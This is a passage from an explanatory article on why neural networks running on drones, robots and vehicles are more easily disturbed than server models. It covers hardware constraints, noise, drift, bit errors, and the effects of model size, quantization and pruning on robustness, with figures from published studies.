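# Why AI that runs on drones, robots and autopilots is easier to disturb than AI on large servers

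## What onboard AI is and what can disturb it

Onboard AI is artificial intelligence that runs on the device it serves, without help from a remote computer. Drones can use it to pick landing spots, cars to find lane markings, satellites to discard cloudy photographs, and phones to recognise their owners' faces. Most of these systems use neural networks, programs whose behaviour depends on thousands to billions of adjustable numbers called weights. Training sets the weights through many small corrections based on example data. The same kind of network can run in a data centre, where electricity and cooling are plentiful, but a machine that flies, drives or orbits has to use a small computer. The question is whether the small computer also makes the AI easier to disturb, and how.

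### Why the model runs on the device

Sending data to a distant server and back takes time. *Onboard Optimization and Learning* (Pavel, Hu and colleagues, 2025), a survey of the field, puts the delay of a cloud model at 200 to 300 milliseconds when uplink bandwidth is low. Road-safety signalling and driving in convoy need an answer within 10 to 100 milliseconds. A car at 100 km/h travels between 5.5 and 8.5 metres while it waits for the cloud model's response.

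The link can also fail altogether. In *Onboard AI*, a report for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Miller and Lohn (2023) mention surgical robots that can malfunction when the network drops out, and battlefields where an enemy can jam the signal or trace it to a soldier's position. If a strike destroys a mobile data centre, all the machines that depend on it lose their AI at once. Privacy is another reason to run AI on the device. The iPhone's face recognition runs on the phone because Apple encrypts the user data it sends to its cloud, and a model there could not work on the encrypted images.

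Some onboard models perform nearly as well as models that run on servers. For example, Google's translation models for phones performed about as well as its data-centre versions when Miller and Lohn examined them.

### What the device lacks

In August 2023, Miller and Lohn listed general constraints on onboard AI. Some come from the device: arithmetic speed, working memory, permanent storage, power, size and weight, and the computing power that other onboard software needs. Others come from the model and its task, including the number of weights, the bits in each weight, the input resolution, the number of models sharing one processor, the required response speed, and any backup needed for safety. Extreme temperatures, humidity and radiation can make chips malfunction, and most satellites have no crew to replace them. Tight budgets lead to cheaper chips and less maintenance.

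The categories still apply, but the hardware has improved. In 2023 even the smallest of Meta's LLaMA language models filled the memory of many data-centre processors. NVIDIA now sells a computer for robots, the Jetson T5000, with 128 GB of memory, several times what such a model needs.

Current products still differ widely. The smallest is the microcontroller, a complete computer on one chip. STMicroelectronics' *STM32N6* introduces the company's most powerful microcontroller, which has a built-in accelerator for neural networks. NVIDIA's Jetson Orin Nano is a board for robots and drones that measures about 7 by 4.5 centimetres. NVIDIA (2025) also offers the DRIVE AGX Thor kit for carmakers' developers, and it makes the Blackwell Ultra for data centres. Memory bandwidth, in the fourth column, is the number of bytes per second that a processor can read from its memory.

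| Class | Product | Memory | Memory bandwidth | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microcontroller | STM32N6 | 4.2 MB on the chip | about 16 GB/s (calculated peak) | about 0.2 W (calculated, accelerator only) |
| Robot or drone board | Jetson Orin Nano 8 GB | 8 GB | 102 GB/s | 7–25 W |
| Car computer | DRIVE AGX Thor developer kit | 64 GB | 273 GB/s | 350 W (whole system) |
| Data-centre accelerator | Blackwell Ultra | 288 GB | 8,000 GB/s | up to 1,400 W |

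STMicroelectronics rates the accelerator at 600 billion operations per second and 3 trillion per second for each watt, which works out to 0.2 watts at full load. The accelerator has two 64-bit connections to memory and, according to STMicroelectronics' *STM32N6 series*, a 1 GHz clock. This gives a maximum read speed of 16 GB per second, and less from memory outside the chip. NVIDIA's newer Rubin chip, already in full production, also has 288 GB of memory but reads 19,200 GB per second, which widens the gap between onboard and server chips.

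Bandwidth matters because a processor generally has to fetch a network's weights from memory each time it runs the network. Seven billion weights of 16 bits each take up 14 GB, which is too much for the Orin Nano. The car computer needs at least 51 milliseconds to read them once, and the Blackwell Ultra needs less than 2. Many robot models produce a movement piece by piece and read the weights again for every piece. Memory therefore limits their speed more than arithmetic does, as *Embodied Foundation Models at the Edge* (Grover, Ranjan and colleagues, 2026) explains in a survey of such models on small computers. On a small board, the cameras and the other processors also use the same memory. The survey reports that diffusion policies, which compute a movement by refining a random draft in steps, can fall from about 30 updates per second when they run alone to between 6 and 12 under a realistic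 load of sensor data.

Power and cooling also limit onboard AI. On a drone or small mobile robot, the computer draws on the same battery as the propellers or wheels. In a car, as Miller and Lohn explain, regulation and industry standards require a power source for the computers that is separate from the main battery, and Tesla designed its driving chip to use only 100 watts of that auxiliary power. Under steady load, a small board heats up and the chip lowers its clock speed to avoid overheating. Grover and colleagues cite throughput losses of up to 60% compared with a cold start. A system that passes a short bench test may therefore be too slow half an hour into a mission.

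Weight is the most obvious limit. NVIDIA's *Jetson Thor Series Modules Datasheet* (2025) lists a single module at about 350 grams, while the small drones in Miller and Lohn's report weigh as little as 250 grams in total. Cooling, circuit boards and a larger battery add more weight. The same limits leave little room for redundancy, which means having a duplicate part that can take over from another or check it. A car has room for some redundancy. Tesla put two independent chips in its driving computer, although one was enough to run the model.

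### Noise, drift, hardware faults and delay

A disturbance is anything that pushes a system off its normal operation. The less a disturbance reduces a system's performance, the more robust the system is. Four disturbances matter most for onboard AI, and the small computer plays a different role in each.

Noise is random error in a measurement, such as the grain in a phone picture taken at dusk. Researchers who test image models usually use the wider term "corruptions", which covers noise, blur, weather and similar defects in the input that no attacker introduced. A small processor does not add noise to the camera's images, so if noise disturbs onboard AI more than AI on large servers, the cause must be the model that fits on the processor.

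Drift is a slower form of distribution shift, a difference between the data a neural network was trained on and the data it receives in use. It builds up over time as sensors age or surroundings change. Similarly, a bathroom scale becomes a little less accurate each year as its spring weakens, though no single reading looks wrong. Drift also affects models on servers, but an engineer can retrain and replace a server's model in an afternoon. A device in the field is harder to monitor and update, and Grover and colleagues note that small computers often lack the capacity to adapt a model on the spot.

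Hardware faults change the computation itself. The basic fault is a bit error, in which a stored or computed 0 becomes a 1, or the reverse. The harm depends on which bit flips. As an 8-bit whole number, 5 is 00000101. Flipping the last bit makes it 4, while flipping the first makes it 133. In the common 32-bit format for fractions, one flipped bit can turn 0.5 into a number with 39 digits, so a format with fewer bits can also limit the damage. When faulty hardware produces a wrong result without raising an alarm, engineers call this silent data corruption. For example, an old laptop with a failing memory chip may save a holiday photo with a coloured stripe across it.

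Error-correcting memory guards against part of this by using spare bits to detect and repair some bit errors. It is not standard on small boards. In its Jetson Orin specifications, NVIDIA lists it for only one module, the industrial version of the largest one.

Inference delay is the time between an observation and the model's output for it. A server computes quickly, but data must travel to and from it over a network. An onboard model avoids the network but computes more slowly, so which has the shorter delay depends on the model and the network connection.

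### Three ways to shrink a model

Quantization stores a model's numbers with fewer bits. If all the weights in one layer of a network lie between −1 and 1, eight bits can represent 256 values in that range, about 0.008 apart, and rounding to the nearest one shifts a weight by at most 0.004. Four bits can represent only 16 values, about 0.13 apart, so rounding can shift a weight by up to 0.067. One unusually large weight widens the range and so the gaps between values for all the other weights, which is why NVIDIA's 4-bit format gives each block of 16 numbers its own scale. Engineers can round a finished model, or they can simulate the rounding during training so that the weights adjust to it, which takes longer. The STM32N6's accelerator has no hardware for floating-point numbers, according to STMicroelectronics' *ST Neural-ART NPU concepts*, so engineers have little choice but to quantize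 models that run on it. A model on a server may well be quantized too, since the Blackwell Ultra also reaches its highest speed with 4-bit numbers.

Pruning removes weights or whole units from a trained network. Pavel and colleagues describe the usual procedure, in which an algorithm scores every weight by importance and deletes the lowest scorers, up to a share the engineer chooses. Unstructured pruning deletes single weights wherever they occur and leaves zeros in their place. An ordinary processor multiplies by zero as slowly as by any other number, so this method saves time only with hardware or software that skips the zeros. Structured pruning removes entire neurons or filters, which leaves a smaller ordinary network that suits small computers better. Some methods prune before or during training instead, and others prune afterwards and use a small sample of data to readjust what remains.

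Distillation trains a small model, the student, to imitate a large one, the teacher. Ordinary training would show the student a photograph with the label "wolf". In distillation the student also gets the teacher's full answer, perhaps 70% wolf, 25% husky and 5% everything else, and is trained to give similar percentages. The student can learn from these percentages that this wolf looks rather like a husky, which it couldn't learn from the label alone. The student is a separate network and can have a different design from the teacher, whereas a quantized or pruned network gets its weights from the original.

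### What "more vulnerable" can mean

The claim that onboard AI is more vulnerable mixes up three comparisons, and evidence for one of them says little about the others.

A comparison between a small model and a large one involves two separately trained networks. The larger network has more weights and often had more training data or a different design, so a difference in robustness may come from any of these. Both can be tested on the same server, without a drone.

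Comparing a compressed model with its original shows the effect of quantization or pruning, because both start from the same network. Compression can reduce a model's robustness while barely changing its clean accuracy, which is its accuracy on undisturbed test data similar to the training data. It can also reduce neither, so a standard test on clean data cannot show whether robustness was lost.

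Running the same software on a small and a large computer shows the effect of the hardware alone. The weights and code are identical, so the same input should produce practically the same output on both machines. The machines differ in when the output arrives, whether heat slows the chip, and how often a bit flips. Grover and colleagues report evidence of this kind. The update rate fell under sensor load because other traffic delayed the policy's access to memory, while the policy itself stayed the same.

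A product's onboard and server models usually differ in several ways at once. Apple's iOS 18 pairs a server model with a phone model of about three billion weights, which Apple has quantized to a mixture of 2 and 4 bits. If the phone model did worse on blurred photographs, the cause could be its size, quantization or hardware, and the test would not show which.

Even a well-controlled comparison can favor either model, depending on how one measures the drop in performance. An example is two hypothetical image classifiers tested on foggy pictures.

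| | Clean accuracy | Accuracy in fog | Fall in points | Fall as a share of clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large model | 90% | 72% | 18 | 20% |
| Small model | 60% | 45% | 15 | 25% |

The small model's accuracy fell from 60% to 45%, and the large model's fell from 90% to 72%. The small model is more robust if the loss is measured in percentage points (15 against 18), but less robust if it is measured as a share of clean accuracy (a quarter against a fifth). Both calculations are right, but counting in points favours the small model because it has fewer correct answers to lose. Dividing by clean accuracy removes that advantage. For somebody choosing a model for a foggy harbour, the large model's higher remaining accuracy matters more than either measure of loss.

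### The closed loop

Accuracy figures of this kind come from tests in which each picture is independent of the others. A program that sorts holiday photographs works under the same conditions. If it puts one picture in a hundred in the wrong folder, that mistake doesn't make the next picture harder to sort.

A vehicle works in a closed loop, meaning that each action changes what the system observes next. If its camera takes 30 pictures a second, a model with a 1% error rate misreads about 18 pictures a minute. Most of these errors may do no harm, because the model can correct them from the next picture, a thirtieth of a second later. Errors are dangerous when each one makes the next more likely. A wrong steering command moves the car towards the edge of the lane, where the view differs from most of the training pictures. The model is more likely to err there, and another wrong command takes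 the car further out. Grover and colleagues describe the same process in robots, whose prediction errors accumulate as worn joints and shifted cameras make the observations less like the training data.

A control loop can correct errors as well as amplify them. Human drivers constantly make small steering errors and correct them without noticing, and a controller that does the same can tolerate a fairly poor model. But it needs fresh observations, because corrections based on old ones can overshoot. Someone in an unfamiliar shower who turns up the hot tap, feels no change and turns it further will scald himself a few seconds later, although each turn was sensible given what he felt. Robots often run their control loops 50 to 100 times a second, which leaves 10 to 20 milliseconds for each cycle. A drone flying at 10 metres per second with 30 updates a second moves 33 centimetres between updates.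 If heat or crowded memory cuts the rate to 6 updates a second, the drone moves 1.7 metres between updates, even though the model is still as accurate on each image.

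## The same vision model in six sizes

Comparing the models in Meta's DINOv3 family comes close to isolating the effect of size from the effects of design and training data. In *DINOv3* (2025), Siméoni, Vo and colleagues describe a vision network with 6.7 billion weights that learned from about 1.7 billion unlabeled images. They distilled it into five smaller networks of the same general design, the smallest with 21 million weights.

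A DINOv3 network turns a picture into a list of numbers that describe its content. A separate, much smaller program can then use those numbers to classify the picture, outline the objects or estimate distances. This suits drones and robots, because the device runs the network only once per image, however many tasks depend on it.

### What each size can do

To compare the sizes, Siméoni and colleagues left each network unchanged and trained only a simple classifier on top of it. They trained it on ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs in 1,000 categories, such as breeds of dog and kinds of kitchen tool, and tested it on other collections. ImageNet-ReaL has ordinary ImageNet photographs with improved labels, so it measures clean accuracy. ImageNet-R has paintings, toys and other renditions of ImageNet objects, and ObjectNet has everyday objects in unusual positions, such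 as a chair lying on its back. These last two collections are a distribution shift for a classifier trained on ordinary photographs.

| Model | Weights | Operations per image (512 × 512 pixels) | Clean accuracy | ImageNet-R | ObjectNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| S | 21 million | 63 billion | 87.0% | 60.4% | 50.9% |
| S+ | 29 million | 79 billion | 88.0% | 68.8% | 54.6% |
| B | 86 million | 216 billion | 89.3% | 76.7% | 64.1% |
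| L | 300 million | 721 billion | 90.2% | 88.1% | 74.8% |
| H+ | 840 million | 1,903 billion | 90.3% | 90.0% | 78.6% |
| 7B (teacher) | 6,716 million | 14,515 billion | 90.4% | 91.1% | 79.0% |

On ordinary photographs, the smallest model scores only 3.4 points below the largest, which has 320 times as many weights. The gap is 30.7 points on the renditions in ImageNet-R and 28.1 points on ObjectNet. The smallest model makes about a third more mistakes than the largest on ordinary photographs and more than four times as many on renditions. The collections differ in difficulty and in the categories they cover, so only scores in the same column are comparable. This is also why the teacher can score higher on renditions than on ordinary photographs.

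As the model shrinks, accuracy falls slowly down to the L size and quickly below it. The H+ model has an eighth of the teacher's weights and scores within about a point of it on all three tests. The L model is 22 times smaller than the teacher and scores 3 points lower on ImageNet-R and 4 points lower on ObjectNet. Going from L to B lowers the score by about 11 points on each shifted test, and going from S+ to S, a cut of only 8 million weights, lowers it by another 8 points on ImageNet-R.

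How much this affects a device depends on which models in the table it can run. At 16 bits each, the H+ model's weights take up 1.7 GB and fit in the 8 GB of a Jetson Orin Nano, but the teacher's 13.4 GB do not. Speed is the harder limit, since at 30 images per second the H+ model needs 57 trillion operations per second and the L model about 22 trillion. Halving the width and height of the images cuts the work by roughly three quarters. A robot with a board of this class may therefore lose very little robustness compared with a server, if it can accept fewer or smaller images. A microcontroller like the STM32N6 needs a network smaller than any in the table. Even with 8-bit weights, the S model takes up five times the chip's on-chip memory, and at the chip's rated speed it would need at least a tenth of a second per image.

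Siméoni and colleagues also ran one picture through the students at many resolutions and displayed the resulting descriptions as colours to see where they changed. The S+ model's description stayed stable between 896 × 512 and 3584 × 2048 pixels, and the H+ model's stayed stable up to 7168 × 4096. This agrees with the table, though a single picture is weak evidence.

Training can matter as much as size. Siméoni and colleagues also distilled the teacher into ConvNeXts, an older type of network that suits many small chips, and compared them with ConvNeXts that other researchers had trained on labelled photographs. With 198 million weights, the ordinary ConvNeXt scored 58.4% on ImageNet-R and the distilled one 81.3%, although the ordinary one was slightly better on clean pictures. A distilled ConvNeXt with 89 million weights scored 77.2%, almost 19 points more than the ordinary network twice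 its size. An engineer who has to use a small network can therefore recover a good deal of robustness by distilling it from a better teacher.

### Noise, blur and other corruptions

The problems an onboard camera usually meets are closer to noise, blur, fog and frost than to renditions and overturned chairs. The standard test for them is ImageNet-C, which Dan Hendrycks and Thomas Dietterich published in 2019. It applies 15 kinds of corruption, each at five strengths, to ImageNet photographs. The usual score gives a model's errors as a percentage of those made by AlexNet, a network from 2012, so lower is better. The DINOv3 teacher scores 19.6.

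Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Accessing Vision Foundation Models via ImageNet-1K*, tested three networks from the previous generation, DINOv2, that Meta had distilled from one teacher. The large network got 86.3% of clean pictures right and the small one 81.2%, a gap of 5 points. On ImageNet-C, where lower is better, the large network scored 31.4, the base network 42.8 and the small one 54.3, a gap of 23 points between large and small. Because an ImageNet-C point is not a percentage point of accuracy, ratios are a fairer comparison. The small network made about 1.4 times as many errors as the large one on clean pictures, and its corruption score was about 1.7 times as high. By either measure, the small network suffers more from corruption than its clean accuracy suggests, but the difference looks smaller as a ratio.

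Zhang and colleagues also trained their own small network on 1.2 million ImageNet pictures, whereas Meta had used 142 million. Their network scored 50.5 on ImageNet-C, a set of corrupted pictures, closing about a third of the gap between Meta's small and base networks. On ImageNet-A, a set of photographs that earlier networks tended to misclassify, it did worse than Meta's small network (31.1% against 34.1%). Better training therefore narrowed the gap on corrupted pictures but did not make the small network more robust in general.

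ImageNet-C scores are averages, which can hide what happens as a disturbance gets stronger. Yu, Feng and colleagues (2026) measured this for three sizes of DINOv3 in *DINOv3 Beats Specialized Detectors*. The model had to mark the altered pixels in a doctored photograph. The score, F1, runs from 0 to 1, where 1 means the model marked exactly the altered pixels. Yu and colleagues froze the DINOv3 weights and trained a small set of additional weights (a method called LoRA) and a small output network. They then added noise or blur to 920 doctored pictures in six steps. The blur figures in the table are the width, in pixels, of the area that the blur mixes together.

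| Model | Undisturbed | Strongest noise | Blur 15 | Blur 19 | Blur 23 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small (S) | 0.80 | 0.77 | 0.49 | 0.37 | 0.29 |
| Base (B) | 0.86 | 0.82 | 0.53 | 0.31 | 0.19 |
| Large (L) | 0.91 | 0.89 | 0.67 | 0.48 | 0.36 |

The large model leads in every column. The base model starts ahead of the small one, loses slightly more under noise, and falls below it under heavy blur when trained with the larger of two LoRA sizes. With the smaller LoRA, the base model stays narrowly ahead at the strongest blur (0.27 against 0.25), and it also stays ahead when Yu and colleagues retrain all the weights.

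The base model seems to have been unusually sensitive to how it was trained. With only 5,123 training pictures and the smaller LoRA, it scored 0.35 even on undisturbed pictures, below the small model's 0.46. Switching to the larger LoRA raised its score to 0.61. The crossing under blur may therefore be due more to how this one network was trained than to its size. Still, the larger model did not always do better, which is a reason to test the exact model that will fly.

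Blur did far more damage than noise at every model size. Yu and colleagues suggest this is because DINOv3 cuts a picture into squares of 16 × 16 pixels and summarises each one. Noise within a square partly averages out, while blur spreads information from one square into the next and removes the fine edges around a pasted object. A model that only has to recognise a truck depends less on such edges, so blur would probably harm it less than it did here.

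### A law that links size to sensitivity

*A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry* (Bubeck and Sellke, 2021) proves a theorem that partly explains why fewer weights should make a network easier to disturb. The theorem concerns a network's sensitivity, or Lipschitz constant, which is the largest possible ratio between a change in the output and the change in the input that caused it. If the sensitivity is 3, changing the input by 0.1 can change the output by at most 0.3. When a network's sensitivity is low, no small disturbance can change its output much.

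Suppose there are n training examples, each made up of d numbers, such as the brightness of d pixels, and each with a label between −1 and 1. The labels contain some noise. Perhaps a tired annotator mislabelled a few pictures, or some pictures are truly ambiguous. Even a perfect model would then have an average squared error, σ², that it could not avoid. A network whose error on the training examples is lower than σ², by some amount ε, must have memorised part of the noise. The theorem states that if such a network has p weights, its sensitivity L is, with high probability, at least of the order

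L ≥ (ε/σ) · √(nd/p),

leaving out logarithmic factors.

The proof relies mainly on a counting argument. It starts with a single network of sensitivity L, chosen before anyone has looked at the data, and labels that are −1 or 1 at random. In many high-dimensional spaces, a function with low sensitivity has almost the same value nearly everywhere, a property called isoperimetry. The network's output can therefore be near 1 for many inputs or near −1 for many inputs, but hardly both. The chance that it outputs a value near the rarer one on a given example is at most about e^(−d/L²). To fit all n examples, it has to do so on a fixed share of them, and the chance of that is at most about e^(−nd/L²).

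But training can choose among roughly e^p noticeably different networks with p weights. The chance that at least one of them fits the data is at most the number of networks times the chance for each, or about e^(p − nd/L²). This is tiny unless p is at least about nd/L², or equivalently, L is at least about √(nd/p).

For example, a million pictures that vary in 100 independent ways give an nd of 100 million. Ignoring the constants, a network with 100 million weights then has a sensitivity of at least 1, and one with a million weights has a sensitivity of at least 10. A disturbance of size 0.1 can shift the output by at most 0.1 when the sensitivity is 1, but could shift it by 1 when the sensitivity is 10. A shift of 1 is half the range from −1 to 1, enough to turn a confident answer into an undecided one.

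Distillation does not remove the problem. Bubeck and Sellke show that when a student fits the noisy data this closely, the bound improves by at most a logarithmic factor in the teacher's size.

### What the law leaves out

The law applies only to networks that fit their training data more closely than the noise allows. A small network may never fit the data that closely, and Bubeck and Sellke mention that engineers can avoid the law by stopping a larger network's training before it does. Such a network can be smooth, and therefore robust, but it makes more errors on clean data. This probably describes the smallest DINOv3 models. With 21 million weights and more than a billion training images, the S model has little room to memorise noise. The law does not explain its weak results on ImageNet-R. A simpler explanation is that it has learned fewer of the features that a drawing of a dog shares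 with a photograph.

Sensitivity also describes the steepest place in the whole function. A network can have one very steep spot and still work well in ordinary fog, because fog may never push an input there. Wu, Huang and Zhang (2023) stress in *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* that a large number of weights is necessary for low sensitivity but does not guarantee it.

They also question how large a robust network has to be. Real photographs may not satisfy isoperimetry, and without that assumption they could prove only a weaker bound of order √(n/p), which does not depend on d. In the example above, one million weights would then be enough for a bound of 1, compared with 100 million under Bubeck and Sellke's version. Under both versions, though, a hundredfold cut in weights raises the bound tenfold.

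For ImageNet, the result depends heavily on how many independent ways photographs are assumed to vary. Bubeck and Sellke assume thousands and estimate, in a passage they call highly speculative, that a robust network would need 10 to 100 billion weights, compared with 100 million to 1 billion in the robustly trained networks of the time. They also cite an estimate of about 40, which would reduce nd to some 560 million. Wu, Huang and Zhang point out that researchers have already fitted networks with 10 to 100 million weights robustly to ImageNet. The law is therefore not a reliable way to calculate how many weights a drone's network needs.

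The law also covers only how well a model fits its training examples, while an operator cares about new pictures. Bubeck and Sellke left the connection between the two open, and *Does Order Matter* (More, Das and colleagues, 2026) proves part of it. If a sufficiently smooth function fits noisy training data too closely, its worst-case error under small disturbances must be larger on new data than on the training data. A smooth model with a good training score is therefore not guaranteed to be robust in the field.

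### Where size does not decide

Most experiments on size and robustness use adversarial examples, which are inputs that an attacker has changed slightly, often invisibly, to cause an error. They are a harsher test than noise from rain or worn sensors, because the attacker searches for the network's weakest point, but they are closer to what the law describes.

In an early comparison, *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?*, Su, Zhang and colleagues (2018) attacked 18 ImageNet networks with between 0.5 and 144 million weights. Networks of the same family were similarly robust, and family mattered more than size. More accurate networks were also easier to fool. Each time the error rate halved, the change an attacker needed shrank by a roughly constant amount. However, one of the most vulnerable networks was a MobileNet, a type designed for phones, with 1.4 million weights and an accuracy of only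 59% on unaltered images.

Khachaturov and Mullins (2024), in *Complexity Matters*, found a similar split with newer networks. Larger networks tended to keep more of their accuracy under attack than smaller ones in the same family, though sometimes only marginally more. Size was a poor predictor when they compared networks from different families. They measured accuracy under attack as a fraction of clean accuracy, so the larger networks' advantage does not simply come from higher starting scores.

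Siméoni and colleagues also list ImageNet-C scores for rival models. Web-DINO, which like DINOv3 has 7 billion weights and learned without labels, scored 31.2, worse than DINOv3's 19.6. EVA-CLIP, with 18 billion weights, scored 33.0. A manufacturer who switches to another family can therefore get a smaller and more robust network, but should expect to lose some robustness when choosing a smaller model from the same family.

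A larger network can even be less robust. In *Do Wider Neural Networks Really Help Adversarial Robustness?* (2020), Wu, Chen and colleagues trained networks of different widths to resist attacks. They counted a picture as robust if the network classified it correctly and no small change could alter the answer. These requirements are separate, since a network that calls everything a cat never changes its answer but is usually wrong. Wider networks classified more pictures correctly, but their answers were less stable. A network ten times as wide as the narrowest was slightly less robust than one five times as wide.

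Training was part of the cause. In this kind of training, a setting determines how much stability counts compared with accuracy. Researchers often choose it on a small network and reuse it on a large one, but Wu, Chen and colleagues found that wide networks need a higher value and become more robust when they get it. Their result is more a reason to adjust the setting for larger networks than a reason to prefer narrow ones.

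Networks that compress pictures, as JPEG does, are another apparent exception. *NIC-RobustBench* (Bychkov, Abud and colleagues, 2026) tested attacks on ten types and found that the generative ones, which reconstruct a picture from a summary of the whole, were among the easiest to disrupt. These were also larger than the others, and the paper notes that size may be part of the reason. It also suggests that generative networks are easier to disrupt because a small change to the summary affects the entire reconstruction, while networks that work on local areas confine the damage. Because the larger networks were also the generative ones, the comparison cannot separate the effect of size from the effect of how the networks reconstruct pictures.

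### Why training against attacks needs a larger network

The most common defence is adversarial training. For each training picture, an algorithm searches for the small change that increases the network's error most, then adjusts the weights so that the network gets the changed picture right as well. The network therefore has to be correct in a small neighbourhood around each training picture, whereas ordinary training only requires it to be correct on the picture itself. The boundary between "cat" and "dog" has to bend around all of these neighbourhoods, and a more complicated boundary takes more weights to describe. Wu, Chen and colleagues credit this explanation to Aleksander Madry and colleagues, who developed the method in its present form.

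Madry's group also measured the effect on handwritten digits, and Bubeck and Sellke compare the results with their law. Below roughly 200,000 weights, networks trained with the defence classified about 10% of the attacked digits correctly, which is no better than guessing. Around that size, accuracy jumped to about 90%, and with 3 million weights it reached 95%. Reading undisturbed digits well takes far fewer than 200,000 weights.

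Later studies of scaling mostly found the same pattern for images. Khachaturov and Mullins confirm a 2024 finding by Brian Bartoldson and colleagues that attacks tend to hurt larger networks less. The pattern is much weaker for language models. Khachaturov and Mullins cite a 2024 study by Nikolaus Howe and colleagues that found little or no correlation between size and robustness.

Searching for harmful changes makes training take several times more computation. A server does that work, but the device has to store the larger network that results. The STM32N6's on-chip memory can hold the robust digit reader's 3 million weights at 8 bits each, though rounding them could undo the training. The memory is too small for the 10 to 100 million weights in the robust ImageNet networks that Wu, Huang and Zhang mention.

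## Image classifiers after pruning and quantization

Researchers have compared pruned and quantized networks with their originals many times since 2019, with conflicting results. Some compressed classifiers handle noise and unfamiliar pictures worse than their originals, others do about as well, and a few do better. Compression can do harm that a test on clean pictures misses, as the arithmetic of a single decision shows.

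### How rounding changes a decision

To quantize a group of weights, software chooses a step size and replaces each weight with the nearest multiple of it. Shen, Edalati and colleagues (2024), in *Robustness to distribution shifts of compressed networks for edge devices*, give the general formula

q = round(w/s + z), with s = (β − α)/(β_q − α_q).

Here w is the weight, q is the whole number that replaces it, and s is the step. The weights range from α to β, and the available whole numbers range from α_q to β_q. The offset z helps when the weights do not lie evenly around zero, and it is 0 in the example below.

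A 4-bit format that uses the whole numbers from −7 to 7 can approximate the weights 0.35, −0.12, 0.06 and −0.23. It divides the range from −0.35 to 0.35 into 14 steps of 0.05. The weight −0.12 equals −2.4 steps, so the software stores −2, which stands for −0.10. Rounding moves no weight by more than half a step, or 0.025.

If the group also contains a weight of 1.40, the range must run from −1.40 to 1.40. The step grows to 0.20, so rounding can change the other weights by up to 0.10, and the weight of 0.06 becomes zero. Eight bits would avoid most of this damage, because with 127 steps on each side of zero, the step would be only 0.011 even with the 1.40 weight included.

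Suppose the network uses these weights to tell a stop sign from a no-entry sign. It multiplies each weight by the strength of one feature in the picture and adds up the products. A positive sum means "stop" and a negative sum means "no entry". The three pictures below lack the feature that the outlier weight multiplies, so the outlier changes the sum only through the step size.

| | Original | 4 bits, step 0.05 | 4 bits, step 0.20 | Two smallest weights pruned |
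|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | 0.35, −0.12, 0.06, −0.23 | 0.35, −0.10, 0.05, −0.25 | 0.40, −0.20, 0, −0.20 | 0.35, 0, 0, −0.23 |
| Clear picture (features 2, 1, 1, 1) | 0.41 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.47 |
| Foggy picture (0.9, 1, 1, 1) | 0.025 | 0.015 | −0.04 | 0.085 |
| Odd picture (0.5, 1, 5, 1) | 0.125 | 0.075 | −0.20 | −0.055 |

All four versions recognise the stop sign in the clear picture. Fog weakens the main feature and brings the original score close to zero. The coarser rounding then shifts the score by 0.065, and the answer becomes "no entry". The same shift would not have changed the answer on the clear picture. Clean test sets contain fewer images with scores this close to zero than foggy ones do, so compression can reduce accuracy in fog while clean accuracy stays almost the same.

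Many chips also round the activations, the values that one layer passes to the next. Engineers often set the range of these values in advance, using a sample of ordinary pictures. If glare produces a value outside that range, the chip replaces it with the nearest limit. This error may never occur in a test on ordinary pictures.

Pruning changes the same sum. The usual method removes the weights closest to zero, here −0.12 and 0.06, which have little effect on the first two pictures. In the odd picture, the third feature is five times as strong as usual, so its small weight contributes 0.30, enough to decide the answer. Without that weight, the network misclassifies the picture. A weight may be small because it is useless or because it is rarely needed, and the method removes both kinds. Retraining adjusts the remaining weights to compensate, but mainly for pictures that are common in the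 training data.

### Early studies of pruning

In *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?*, Hooker, Courville and colleagues (2019) studied which images a classifier handles worse after compression. They trained 30 copies of ResNet-50, a widely used classifier, at each of several pruning levels. Removing 90% of the weights lowered clean accuracy on ImageNet only from 76.7% to 72.6%. The loss was uneven, and in 637 of the 1,000 categories the change in accuracy differed significantly from the overall change. Quantization to 8 bits had this effect in only 119 or 144 categories, depending on the method.

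The heavily pruned networks' most common answer differed from the original networks' most common answer for about a tenth of the test pictures. These pictures were hard, and an unpruned network got only 40% of them right. Volunteers who inspected a sample found that 44% of them required a fine distinction, such as between two kinds of crab, compared with 9% of the other pictures. A fifth had a wrong or inadequate label. Some of these pictures therefore had no clear right answer, so counting changed answers overstates the harm.

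The tests on corrupted pictures are stronger evidence. Removing 90% of the weights cut accuracy under impulse noise, which sets scattered pixels to extreme values, from 42.2% to 25.3%. This is a relative loss of 40%, compared with 8% on pictures with altered brightness and 5% on clean ones. When 70% of the weights were removed, the relative loss under impulse noise was 10%.

In *Lost in Pruning*, Liebenwein, Baykal and colleagues (2021) measured the largest share of a network's weights they could remove before accuracy fell by more than half a percentage point. Most of their networks classified CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny pictures in ten categories. ResNet-20, a small network, could lose 85% of its weights when tested on clean pictures but only 67% on corrupted ones, and almost none under some kinds of noise. For VGG-16, an older design, the share fell from 98% on clean pictures to 81%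 on corrupted ones. The researchers could generally remove less by pruning whole filters, the method that suits small computers best, than by pruning single weights.

The half-point limit is strict, and the extra damage was smaller than these percentages may suggest. Pruning ResNet-20 raised its error by up to 2 or 3 percentage points more on corrupted pictures than on clean ones. Liebenwein and colleagues still advised engineers not to prune at all if the input may change unexpectedly.

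In *A Winning Hand*, Diffenderfer, Bartoldson and colleagues (2021) found pruned networks that were more robust than the originals. They compared six methods on five networks, removing between 50% and 95% of the weights. Two traditional methods, which prune during or after ordinary training, reduced accuracy on corrupted pictures, as in the earlier studies. The other four came from research on "lottery tickets", small networks inside a large one that can learn the task on their own. Two of these prune a trained network, restart the learning schedule and train again, in some cases after resetting the surviving weights to early values. They moderately improved accuracy on both clean and corrupted pictures. The other two never train the weights and only search a random network for a good subset to keep. They improved accuracy on corrupted pictures more, but sometimes slightly reduced it on clean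 ones.

The choice of method does not fully explain the conflict, because Liebenwein and colleagues also restarted the learning schedule after each round of pruning. The size of the starting network probably matters too. Diffenderfer and colleagues got better results at high pruning levels when they started with larger networks. In *Lost in Pruning*, a wide ResNet had almost as much room for pruning on corrupted pictures (96%) as on clean ones (98%).

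The methods behind the gains in *A Winning Hand* remove scattered single weights, which is a practical problem for a drone. Diffenderfer and colleagues acknowledge that the memory savings they calculate would need specialised hardware.

### Eight-bit networks

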